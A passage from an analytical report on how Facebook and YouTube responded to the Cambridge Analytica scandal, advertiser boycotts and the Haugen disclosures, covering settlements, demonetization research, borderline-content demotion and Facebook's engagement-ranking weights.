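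| People can no longer find a user by typing in a phone number or email address | April 2018 | Features and defaults |
| A link above the news feed shows users which apps have their data and lets them remove apps | April 2018 | Features and defaults |
| Facebook closes more of the interfaces that developers use and restricts personality quizzes | April to July 2019 | Limits on access to data |

Some of these changes dealt with larger leaks than Kogan's. Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, admitted that strangers had copied profiles by searching for phone numbers and email addresses, and that most people on Facebook could have had their public profile copied this way. The restrictions also lasted, and in October 2025 Facebook was still directing developers to a review process if they wanted more than basic access for their apps.

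The investigation of apps accomplished less, at least in public. In *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (2026), Jason Kint, a critic of the company, writes that Facebook fought to keep its internal report sealed, and that the public saw it only after about five years, through a lawsuit. The report showed that tens of thousands of developers associated with countries such as China, Russia and Iran had had access to user data. Kint argues that Zuckerberg had presented the investigation to Congress as the way to find out whether there were other Cambridge Analyticas, but few people were still asking by the time an answer became public.

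### The Federal Trade Commission's order

Since 2012, Facebook had been under an FTC order that barred it from misleading users about privacy. The order gave the agency legal power over the company that it would not have had over a first offender. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order, then the largest privacy penalty ever. The commissioners approved the settlement 3 to 2.

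Facebook (2020) reported revenue of $55.838 billion and a profit of $22.112 billion for 2018. Set against that year, the penalty comes to:

- 5 ÷ 55.838 = 0.09, or 9 percent of revenue, which Facebook took in every 33 days;
- 5 ÷ 22.112 = 0.23, or 23 percent of profit, which Facebook earned in about 12 weeks.

The penalty was a substantial loss, equal to nearly a quarter of a year's profit, and Facebook's profit fell by 16 percent in 2019. But its revenue grew by $14.9 billion that year, almost three times the penalty.

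The new order, which runs for 20 years, also changed how Facebook makes decisions about privacy. The company had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors and appoint compliance officers whom only that committee can remove. Staff must carry out a privacy review before launching or changing any product. An outside assessor checks the program every two years and may not rely mainly on what managers say. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company is complying, and risks civil and criminal penalties for certifying falsely. Facebook must also cut off developers who cannot justify their need for user data.

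Some of these requirements overlap with measures Facebook had already taken in 2018. Facebook could have dropped those measures at any time, but failing to meet the requirements would violate a federal order.

The scandal also helped supporters of new privacy laws. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, and legislators named Cambridge Analytica in the bill's findings. The act lets Californians see the data a business holds about them, have it deleted and forbid its sale. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, but the EU had adopted it two years earlier.

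### Researchers lose access

The 2018 restrictions also affected outside researchers, because they used the same interfaces as commercial developers. Until April 2018, any app could read the posts and comments on any Facebook page. A political scientist could, for example, write a short program to collect every comment under a party's posts during an election. After the change, such a program needed Facebook's approval, so the company could decide who studied its platform and for what purpose.

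Facebook had some reason to be wary of academics. Kogan was an academic who had worked with Facebook on earlier research, and his app's own description was "a research app used by psychologists". But he had taken data from people's profiles, while much of the data researchers lost access to was posts that anyone could read on the website. Facebook could have restricted access to profile data and still let researchers collect public posts.

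The loss made other problems harder to study from outside. Researchers came to depend more on Facebook's own tools, such as CrowdTangle, which tracked popular public posts until Meta closed it in 2024.

### Eight years of settlements

The legal cases lasted much longer than the public's interest. The table includes the FTC's penalty for comparison.

| Who brought the case | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
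| US Securities and Exchange Commission, over misleading statements to investors | Settled in July 2019 | $100 million |
| FTC | Settled in July 2019 | $5 billion |
| UK Information Commissioner | Facebook paid in November 2019 | £500,000 |
| Facebook users | Court approved the settlement in October 2023 | $725 million |
| Shareholders, against Meta's directors | Court approved the settlement in April 2026 | $190 million |
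| 46 states and two territories | Settled in August 2026 | $459 million |
| New Mexico | Judge ordered payment in October 2026; Meta plans to appeal | $25 billion |

The British fine was worth about six minutes of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The users' settlement was far larger, but about 29 million people filed claims for a share of it. An appeals court upheld the settlement in February 2025, according to the law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld, and payments began later that year. The Express Tribune's *Facebook settlement payouts begin as $725M privacy case distributes payments* put the average payment at around $30. In late 2018, Facebook was earning about that much per user each year. In June 2026 the administrators were preparing a second round of payments, using uncollected money from the first.

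The shareholders accused Meta's directors of failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to the FTC's $5 billion penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion. The trial began in July 2025, and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. Insurers are paying the $190 million settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The money goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on the company's behalf.

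The 46 states settled their claims as part of a much larger agreement over harm to teenagers. In return, they gave up any further claims over Cambridge Analytica, including those based on facts not yet discovered. New Mexico, which had sued in 2021, did not join them. After a two-week trial, a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer-protection law 43 million times. The law allows up to $5,000 for each violation, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta settles multi-billion-dollar lawsuit for harming, deceiving users*. The judge's $25 billion comes to about $580 per violation.

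If the New Mexico judgment survives the appeal, Meta will pay five times the FTC's penalty, or about 13 percent of its 2025 advertising revenue. Not all of that amount concerns Cambridge Analytica, since the case also covered misleading statements about hate speech (Stan, 2026, *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*). A shareholder suit in California is ongoing, and an appeals court revived the District of Columbia's case in 2025.

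Meta's payments, excluding New Mexico, total about $6.3 billion over seven years, or 11 percent of its 2018 revenue. Including New Mexico would bring the total to more than $31 billion. Executives in 2018 could not have confidently predicted either figure. Fear of lawsuits may have encouraged them to act, but for eight years the payments were small enough for Meta to make without changing its business.

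### Why limits on outsiders were cheap

Facebook could afford to shut developers out because they brought in very little of its income. Everything other than advertising came to $825 million in 2018, or 1.5 percent of revenue. Apps had once helped Facebook indirectly by giving people more to do with their accounts, but by 2014 the company had decided it could manage without offering developers data on users' friends.

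Advertisers can target Facebook users without receiving their personal data. A shoe shop can ask Facebook to show an advertisement to women in their thirties who like running, and Facebook picks the women without telling the shop their names. A political campaign can upload a list of its supporters and have Facebook find other users who resemble them. The ICO found that AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had worked closely with SCL, used this standard tool for the official Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. The tool did not require Kogan's data, and Facebook did not include it among its nine changes of April 2018.

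Restricting outsiders' access to user data may even have strengthened Facebook's position, because a list of someone's friends is valuable to a company that wants to start a rival network. Facebook also closed Partner Categories, which had let data brokers offer their own targeting to Facebook's advertisers. That could have cost Facebook some sales, but it also left advertisers more dependent on Facebook's own data about its users.

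Limits on Facebook's own use of data would have cost the company more, and it accepted very few. The FTC barred it from using phone numbers that people had provided for account security to target ads, and required their consent for new uses of facial recognition. Otherwise Facebook could keep collecting data on what people did on its services and using it to choose their ads. California's law giving people the right to forbid the sale of their data was also a smaller threat to Facebook than to data brokers, because Facebook keeps the data and sells access to people's attention. Its advertising revenue grew by 27 percent in 2019, to $69.7 billion.

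## YouTube's advertisers and the changes of 2017 to 2019

Facebook's advertisers kept buying ads through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but a year earlier, in March 2017, more than 250 companies had stopped advertising on YouTube within days. Smaller groups left in November 2017 and February 2019. These advertisers wanted brand safety, meaning that their ads would not appear beside material that would embarrass them. YouTube could mostly provide this by moving the ads, without changing what it recommended to viewers.

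### Advertisements beside extremist videos

On February 9, 2017, The Times (2017) of London reported that an advertisement for a Mercedes saloon had appeared on a video with the Islamic State flag and a song praising jihad. An advertisement for the hospice charity Marie Curie had appeared on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. Neither advertiser had chosen the video. Advertisers bought space through automated auctions, in which their agencies bid to reach a particular person on whatever page or video that person opened. Someone who had visited a carmaker's website might see its advertisement weeks later on an extremist video. Blacklists meant to prevent this often failed.

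The person who posted the video could also earn money from it, keeping 55 percent of the advertising income. The Times put the usual rate at $5 to $8 per thousand views or clicks. If that is the total before the split, a video with 100,000 views brought in $500 to $800, and its maker got $275 to $440. Sometimes the money went to the owner of a song on the soundtrack instead. Google had to approve anyone who earned money from videos, so it had apparently approved supporters of extremist groups.

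The big withdrawals came five weeks later. The Guardian had pulled its advertising by March 16, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. The next day the British government halted its YouTube ads and called in Google executives to explain why the ads had run beside hate speech, according to Fortune's *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017). Soon afterwards, IBTimes UK's *Major brands continue to distance themselves from Google's YouTube* reported that 250 companies had withdrawn, including HSBC, McDonald's and Volkswagen. American companies joined them, including AT&T, which didn't resume advertising on YouTube until January 2019.

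Google opened a review on Friday, March 17, apologized on Monday and announced new policies on Tuesday. Google had a lot to lose in Britain, its largest market outside the United States, which brought in $7.8 billion in 2016, nearly 9 percent of its revenue, according to Fortune (2017). On Monday its European chief, Matt Brittin, would not say whether Google would start looking for extremist videos itself, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google apologises over ads on extremist material* (2017). Yvette Cooper, a Labour member of Parliament, complained that Google should not act only when it stood to lose advertising revenue.

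Tuesday's announcement, Schindler (2017), in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, was mainly about where advertisements would run. Google promised to:

- remove advertisements from more material that attacked people for their race, religion or gender;
- keep advertisements off potentially objectionable videos unless the advertiser asked for them;
- let advertisers exclude sites and channels from all their campaigns at once;
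- hire "significant numbers" of people to review questionable content, and settle advertisers' complaints within hours.

Schindler, Google's chief business officer, also said that YouTube was closely reviewing what it allowed on the site at all. About six years later, Google still let advertisers choose between expanded, standard and limited ranges of videos. In April 2017, YouTube stopped letting video makers earn advertising money until their channel had 10,000 views.

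### Videos made for children and videos of children

In November 2017 the writer James Bridle and several newspapers drew attention to videos that put popular cartoon characters into violent or sexual scenes. Small children came across the videos through search and recommendations, sometimes in YouTube Kids, an app meant to be safe for them. Later that month The Times reported that ads for well-known brands were running on videos of lightly dressed children where adults had left sexual comments. Mars, Adidas, Lidl and Deutsche Bank were among the companies that suspended their advertising.

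Within about a week YouTube had removed more than 150,000 videos and turned off comments on more than 625,000. In early December its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, said that in 2018 Google would have over 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. In January 2018, after one of YouTube's biggest stars had posted a video showing the body of a man who had killed himself, the company raised the threshold for earning ad revenue to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. YouTube said 99 percent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The change left YouTube with far fewer channels to check and lost it very little revenue.

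Comments caused another scandal in February 2019, when an American video maker, Matt Watson, showed that men were using the comments on innocent home videos of children to point one another to particular moments in them. Nestlé and Disney suspended their advertising, according to the press summary of the British Home Office (2019), and AT&T left again only a month after returning. YouTube turned off comments on tens of millions of videos, and by the end of the month it had announced that it would not allow comments on most videos of young children.

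That took away the men's meeting place, but Watson had also shown that after a few clicks on such videos, YouTube recommended little else. In June 2019 YouTube said that it would recommend fewer videos of minors in risky situations. It would not stop recommending videos of children altogether, telling The New York Times that recommendations brought in most of the audience and that removing them would hurt the people who made the videos.

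| Change | Date | Kind of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements stay off more kinds of video unless the advertiser chooses otherwise | March 2017 | Features and defaults |
| Channels need 10,000 views to earn advertising money | April 2017 | Rules and staffing |
| Google plans for over 10,000 people working on harmful content | December 2017 | Rules and staffing |
| Channels need 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing to earn | January 2018 | Rules and staffing |
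| YouTube recommends less borderline content | January 2019 | Rules and staffing |
| Most videos of young children have no comments | February 2019 | Features and defaults |

### How demonetization works

Demonetization means leaving a video online while removing or limiting the advertising that pays its maker. It suits a company under pressure from advertisers, because the advertiser gets its distance from the video and YouTube doesn't have to defend a decision to delete it. Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*, set out the procedure as it stood in the summer of 2020:

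1. A channel that passes the earning threshold applies to YouTube's partner program, and software and human reviewers check its theme, its latest and most popular videos and its descriptions.
2. When the maker uploads a video, software compares it with guidelines for advertisers. These are stricter than the rules for staying on the site and also cover swearing and "controversial or sensitive" subjects. A maker who uploads the video privately first gets a decision in 20 to 60 minutes.
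3. The software can change that decision several times in the first 48 hours, and again later depending on how viewers react.
4. A yellow dollar sign tells the maker that the video has lost advertising. The maker can then ask for a human review, which takes from a few hours to several weeks. YouTube gives priority to videos with a lot of traffic.

Video makers told Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (*Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*) that a video gets most of its views in its first few days, so someone who wins an appeal a week later has already lost much of the income.

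### Errors and their cost to small and minority creators

Dunna and colleagues followed 354,884 new videos from 9,695 channels for seven weeks in 2020, checking each one for signs of advertising at least every two hours. About 0.5 percent lost their ads after publication. YouTube later restored ads on more than a quarter of those videos, which suggests its software made many mistakes.

Small channels fared worse.

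| Subscribers | Share of videos that lost advertising | Share of those that got it back | Median time for restored videos to reach their final status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

Large channels may have had a higher success rate because reviewers favored them, because they appealed more often, or because they had better cases. The longer wait for small channels is consistent with a queue that puts popular videos first.

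A channel that loses advertisements may also lose part of its audience. The researchers compared each channel's growth in views in the week before a demonetization with its growth in the week after, and did the same for channels that had lost no advertising. The affected channels did worse by 11.8 percentage points on average, and by 30.3 points if they had between 100,000 and a million subscribers. The comparison covers 226 videos from 109 channels, and something else, such as a controversy, could have reduced both the advertising and the views.

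The evidence is mixed on whether videos about minorities lost advertising more often than others. Three video makers ran a test, which Kingsley and colleagues describe but did not repeat. They uploaded 100 videos with words such as "gay" and "lesbian" in the titles, and 33 lost their advertising. When they replaced those words with "friend" or "happy" and uploaded the 33 videos again, all of them kept it. By contrast, Dunna and colleagues found that videos on LGBTQ subjects lost advertising at almost the same rate as others (0.51 percent against 0.50), though fewer of them got it back (21 percent against 30). The figures for videos about Black Lives Matter protests were similar.

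These findings are compatible. Dunna and colleagues could count only videos that lost advertising after the public could see them, while the video makers were testing YouTube's check at upload. A video maker who knows that a word in the title will cost money can change it before publishing, and the researchers would then never count that video. YouTube may also have corrected its software between the two tests. In the later data, videos about Islam had the worst results. 4.2 percent of them lost advertising, more than eight times the average, and only 1.9 percent of those got it back. The researchers watched a sample of the videos but could not work out why.

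Kingsley and colleagues interviewed 20 video makers, including some LGBTQ people who said they did not make videos on LGBTQ topics, partly because they feared losing income. One plaintiff in a lawsuit against YouTube said sponsors had cut payments from $8,000 a video to $800.

Demonetization did not cut off income to the people advertisers had complained about. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard 2022), a study of 184,218 advertisements, found that well-known brands appeared about as often on conspiracy videos as on mainstream ones. Advertisements that were probably predatory or deceptive were almost 11 times as common on the conspiracy videos. In the same study, 53 percent of demonetized channels sent viewers to other sites where they could pay the creator directly.

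### The decision to recommend less borderline content

Moving advertisements does not change what people watch. Since at least 2017, critics had accused YouTube of leading viewers toward ever more extreme videos because these kept them watching. On January 25, 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed investigation of this pattern (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*), YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It said it would also recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, giving as examples fake miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false accounts of the September 11 attacks.

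The videos stayed on the site, where people could still find them by searching, and subscribers to a channel could still see its videos among their recommendations. To identify such videos, YouTube paid people to watch samples and judge them by published guidelines. Each sample received up to nine opinions, and doctors judged medical claims. YouTube then trained software on those judgments and applied it to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

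The change affected the ranking, but it belongs with the changes to rules and staffing because YouTube went on scoring videos as before and pushed down those that its reviewers and software had flagged. The pressure for it came more from journalists, researchers and politicians than from advertisers, who could protect themselves by moving their advertisements.

### What the 70 percent measures

In June 2019 Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* said that views of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50 percent in the United States. In December YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the fall at 70 percent and attributed it to more than 30 separate changes. The 70 percent figure compares American viewing time in January 2019 with four weeks that September and October, and covers only borderline content recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe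 to.

The definition covers only borderline videos that people watched through recommendations, from channels they did not subscribe to. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of borderline video a day in January, 40 of them in this way. A 70 percent fall would cut the 40 hours to 12. If viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites stayed the same, the total would fall from 100 hours to 72, or by 28 percent. YouTube has not published the real proportions. It also decides which videos are borderline, so the figures for both before and after the fall leave out any video that its software misses.

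YouTube gave up little to achieve this. It estimated that borderline content was "a fraction of 1%" of what Americans watched. Even if all of it had come from such recommendations, a 70 percent cut would have removed less than 0.7 percent of viewing time, and most people presumably watched something else instead. Facebook gave up far more when it tried chronological feeds in 2020.

### Independent tests

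The most direct outside test partly supports YouTube. For 15 months between October 2018 and February 2020, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, started each day from the newest videos on about 1,100 news and information channels and recorded the 20 videos YouTube suggested watching next. They collected over 8 million recommendations and trained a program on examples to estimate how many of the suggested videos promoted conspiracy theories. When they checked the program by hand, 78 percent of the videos it flagged promoted conspiracy theories, and it caught 86 percent of the videos that did.

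At the end of 2018, almost 10 percent of the recommendations were conspiratorial. The share fell to 3 percent by early June 2019, then rose partway back. The researchers also weighted each recommendation by the views of the video it appeared beside, because recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. By this measure, the share began rising again in May 2019, and at the end of the study it was only 40 percent lower than when YouTube announced the change.

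The two results differ because YouTube acted mostly on whole channels. Ten channels that had together supplied over 20 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations fell to less than 0.5 percent. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5 percent to 25 percent. These five mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones, and the large channels among them drew traffic from mainstream channels. Faddoul and colleagues also found no recommendations of conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, though YouTube hosted many. They concluded that YouTube could detect such material when it wanted to, and that it chose what to demote as a matter of policy.

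The test used no accounts, so it measured what YouTube recommended to someone with no watch history. Someone who had watched conspiracy videos for years would have seen more of them. The starting point may also overstate the effect of YouTube's changes, because the announcement came just after a peak and some of the fall might have happened anyway.

Tucker (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, found that sharing of the demoted videos also trended downward on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement. But on Reddit, people shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall, perhaps because those channels had turned to milder material that YouTube still recommended.

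It is harder to show that the recommendations had been changing what people watched. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos were not more common late in a session or in long sessions, although they should have been if the recommendations were drawing people toward the far right. Only 36 percent of views of far-right videos came straight after another YouTube video, while 41 percent came from a page outside YouTube. People who watched far-right videos also read far-right websites.

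These data help show how much harm there was for YouTube's change to undo, but they don't test the 70 percent figure, because nearly all of them come from before the change or from its first months. The records covered only desktop computers and did not include the recommendations people saw. In them, far-right videos grew from 0.17 to 0.30 percent of viewing time between 2016 and 2019, though the number of regular viewers did not grow. Hosseinmardi and colleagues think people's existing tastes explain this better than the ranking does, but they accept that their evidence can't rule out the ranking as a cause.

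Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, did record recommendations. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 American volunteers used a browser extension that logged what YouTube suggested and what they watched. The researchers had lists of extremist channels and of "alternative" ones, which give discredited views a respectable hearing. They then counted how often someone went down a "rabbit hole", adding one condition at a time:

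| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer follows a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel is of a more extreme type than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer does not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribes to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

It happened about once in 10,000 visits. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93 percent of the views of alternative channels and 85 percent of the views of extremist ones. Of the time spent on extremist channels, 80 percent came from 0.6 percent of the participants.

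These numbers are consistent with YouTube's account, but there are no comparable numbers from before 2019. The change may have worked, rabbit holes may always have been rare, or the people most likely to go down one may have done so earlier and already become subscribers. Chen and colleagues mention this last possibility and call their count a lower bound. If the sample is representative, 3 percent of American adults amounts to more than 7 million people over the five months.

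The tests make it likely that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos to people who had not asked for them, though the drop was smaller where most viewers were. Nobody outside the company has measured how much the change affected what those people believed, or how much of the 70 percent drop would have occurred without it. The change outlasted the first wave of criticism. By March 2021, YouTube had extended it to every country where it operated, with the goal of keeping views of borderline content from such recommendations below 0.5 percent of all views.

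### Did YouTube stop maximizing viewing time?

YouTube once ranked videos largely by clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it switched to viewing time, because viewers who feel misled soon stop watching. In its January 2019 announcement, YouTube said that it had added measures of satisfaction "a few years ago", after viewers complained about clickbait, and that it now considered likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". In the surveys, some viewers rate a video they have watched, and software uses their ratings to predict how other people would rate other videos.

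YouTube used this alongside viewing time. In a later guide, YouTube says it measures whether people choose to watch a video, how long they watch, and whether they enjoy it. A 2019 paper by Google engineers, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describes a system of this kind for YouTube, which weights predicted likes and ratings as well as predicted clicks and viewing time. YouTube does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much viewing time it would give up for a better rating.

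Satisfaction surveys also miss videos that please the viewer and harm someone else, though they can catch videos that people regret watching. A viewer who believes that the earth is flat may watch an hour-long video about it to the end and give it five stars. YouTube therefore needed separate reviewers for borderline content.

YouTube went further with news. From 2017 it favored established news organizations in search results and in the panel of videos to watch next, and it has said that for news, science and history the quality of information matters "much more than engagement". If that description is accurate, YouTube changed what its ranking rewarded on those subjects. But news made up only about 11 percent of viewing in the data of Hosseinmardi and colleagues. For music, games and most entertainment, increasing viewing time remained one of YouTube's main goals. It was helped by features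 such as autoplay, which lawyers attacked in the trial that led to the 2026 verdict against the company.

### What the withdrawals cost YouTube

Google's parent company, Alphabet, published YouTube's advertising revenue for the first time in February 2020. Revenue was $8.15 billion in 2017, $11.16 billion in 2018 and $15.15 billion in 2019, which is growth of 37 percent and then 36 percent. Alphabet gave no figure for 2016, so it is impossible to say how much the withdrawals of March 2017 slowed growth that year. Any later damage was too small to stop revenue from growing.

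Google could not have known this in March 2017. Dozens of well-known companies were leaving, with no date for their return, and Google could give them what they wanted at a modest cost. It had to pay reviewers, and stricter defaults left fewer videos on which to sell advertisements. But YouTube kept recommending videos to viewers in the same way for almost two years.

### The 2020 boycott of Facebook

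Stop Hate for Profit, the boycott of July 2020, drew about four times as many advertisers as the walkout from YouTube and got less from Facebook. Even the largest advertisers supplied only a small part of Facebook's income. The research firm Pathmatics estimated that the top 100 had accounted for 6 percent of advertising revenue in 2019, while Facebook told investors that their share in the second quarter of 2020 was 16 percent. Taking the higher figure, the 12 percent cut that the biggest spenders made in July comes to

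0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019,

or 1.9 percent of one month's revenue and about 0.6 percent of the quarter's. The loss would have been around $140 million, in a quarter when Facebook's revenue still rose.

Mark Zuckerberg seems to have made a similar calculation. According to The Information, a technology news site, he told employees that the advertisers would soon be back and that Facebook would not change its policies over a threat to a small percentage of its revenue. Facebook did make some public concessions. It said it would label posts that it left up as newsworthy even though they broke its rules, and it banned more kinds of hateful advertisements. It agreed to an outside audit of its brand safety controls and created a senior civil rights position. In October it banned Holocaust denial, as the organizers had wanted, but by then it was also under pressure over the coming presidential election.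 None of these announcements concerned what the news feed was built to increase.

The difference between the advertisers' shares of revenue is probably only part of the explanation, and Alphabet has never published a comparable figure for YouTube. The two groups also asked for different things. A company that found its advertisement on a jihadist video wanted the advertisement moved and none of its money paid to the person who had posted the video, and YouTube could arrange both. Facebook's advertisements appeared between posts in a feed, and Facebook usually paid nothing to the people who wrote them. Moving the advertisements would have solved little, because the organizers objected to the posts being on Facebook at all.

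They were therefore asking Facebook to take sides in a political argument four months before an election, when many conservatives already accused it of censorship. Any concession that pleased the boycott's organizers would have angered other people with power over the company. Most companies had also joined the boycott only for July, in a year when many were cutting their advertising anyway because of the pandemic. Firms that depended on Facebook to find customers had good reason to return in August.

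Advertisers did get something more lasting that September, when Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to common definitions of harmful content with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertisers' group that shut down in 2024. Companies could use the definitions to see what kinds of material their advertisements might appear beside, but the definitions did not commit the platforms to recommending less of it.

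## The Haugen disclosures and Facebook's ranking system

By late 2020 advertisers and platforms had agreed on what counted as harmful content, but outsiders still knew little about how Facebook's ranking treated it. Facebook employees had studied the question for years through surveys and experiments. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal documents before she left in 2021. She disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, and Congress received redacted copies, according to NPR (2021).

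The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on the documents in September 2021. In October, a wider group of news organizations reported on the documents as the Facebook Papers, and Haugen testified to the US Congress and the British Parliament. She alleged that Facebook's leaders had repeatedly and knowingly put the company's image and profits ahead of the public good.

### The Instagram surveys

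A much-quoted line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," came from a 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns. The slide summarized a survey in six countries. Researchers asked Instagram users whether they had had certain problems anywhere in their lives in the past 30 days, then asked whether Instagram had made one of their reported problems better, made it worse or had no effect. Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the second question about body image, so a third of them is fewer than 50, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides that the company released with its own comments.

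In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), objected that the "one in three" were girls who already had body image problems, and that the survey couldn't show what had caused those problems. She added that on 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, more girls thought Instagram had helped than thought it had hurt. The table gives her figures for five of the problems. Any figures she left out of the last column were calculated by subtraction.

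| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Another 2019 survey covered 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. The Journal reported that among those with suicidal thoughts, 6 percent of the Americans and 13 percent of the British traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that only 16 respondents had done so, or 0.6 percent of everyone surveyed, which it rounded up to 1 percent. It also said the slide had left out teenagers whose problems had not started on Instagram, and that this alone roughly doubled the percentages.

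A third finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, came from focus groups and interviews with 40 teenagers. The researchers had specifically recruited teenagers who were struggling, and the discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

Facebook was right that these studies could not show how many teenagers Instagram had harmed. But its objections apply equally to the figures it quoted in its defense, which came from the same small groups and the same kind of question. Feeling worse matters most for girls who already feel bad about their bodies, so a third of that group reporting this is a serious warning, even if they are a small part of all teenage girls. Facebook routinely ran randomized experiments on its products and could have followed up with a much better study.

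### How meaningful social interactions worked

The ranking documents concerned a change that Facebook had presented as a sacrifice. In January 2018, while the company was being criticized over Russia's use of the platform in the 2016 election, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favor interaction with friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook.

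*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal memos that Facebook also had a business motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave.

The new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), gave points for each reaction to a post:

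| Reaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare with added text | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It arranged the feed to maximize this interaction.

The weights came partly from experiments in which some people got a few more likes or comments than usual on their posts. Facebook used the results to estimate how many more posts people would write in response, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried. Whether Facebook treated an interaction as "meaningful" therefore depended partly on whether it kept people posting.

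A comment counted whether it was kind or furious. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own company's posts, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant and none of the shares had added text, the post earned

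13,000 × 5 + 16,000 × 30 = 545,000 points,

before any adjustment for who knew whom. A post that people merely liked would have needed 545,000 likes to match it.

Tests in August 2018 found that the change had done much of what Facebook wanted. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts from close friends and relatives were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Facebook had changed the ranking objective itself while under heavy criticism, and was willing to lose some viewing time. But the new objective also served the company's own interests, and staff soon began to report side effects.

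### What Facebook's staff found

Publishers and political parties had noticed what the new ranking rewarded. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team thought the change had led it to increase the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

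Publishers had a motive to blame the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 percent in the first half of 2018. The political parties' admissions are more persuasive, because a party gains little by admitting to Facebook that it has become nastier. But these admissions are still estimates by the people involved, and politics in Poland and Spain was bitter for other reasons too. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing long before the platform existed.

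The company's data scientists, who could check the posts themselves, found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which MSI weighted heavily. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) reports that they also found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts.

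Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the Post for stressing anger when Facebook had given all five new emoji the same weight. Users also clicked "angry" only 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, the angry reactions were worth about 3 percent as much as the likes. They had more effect on the posts where they were concentrated, but "angry" was a small part of a formula that favored any strong response.

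The formula also weakened Facebook's moderation. When software flagged a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its ranking score, which was usually enough to push it far down the feed. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

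### The proposed fixes

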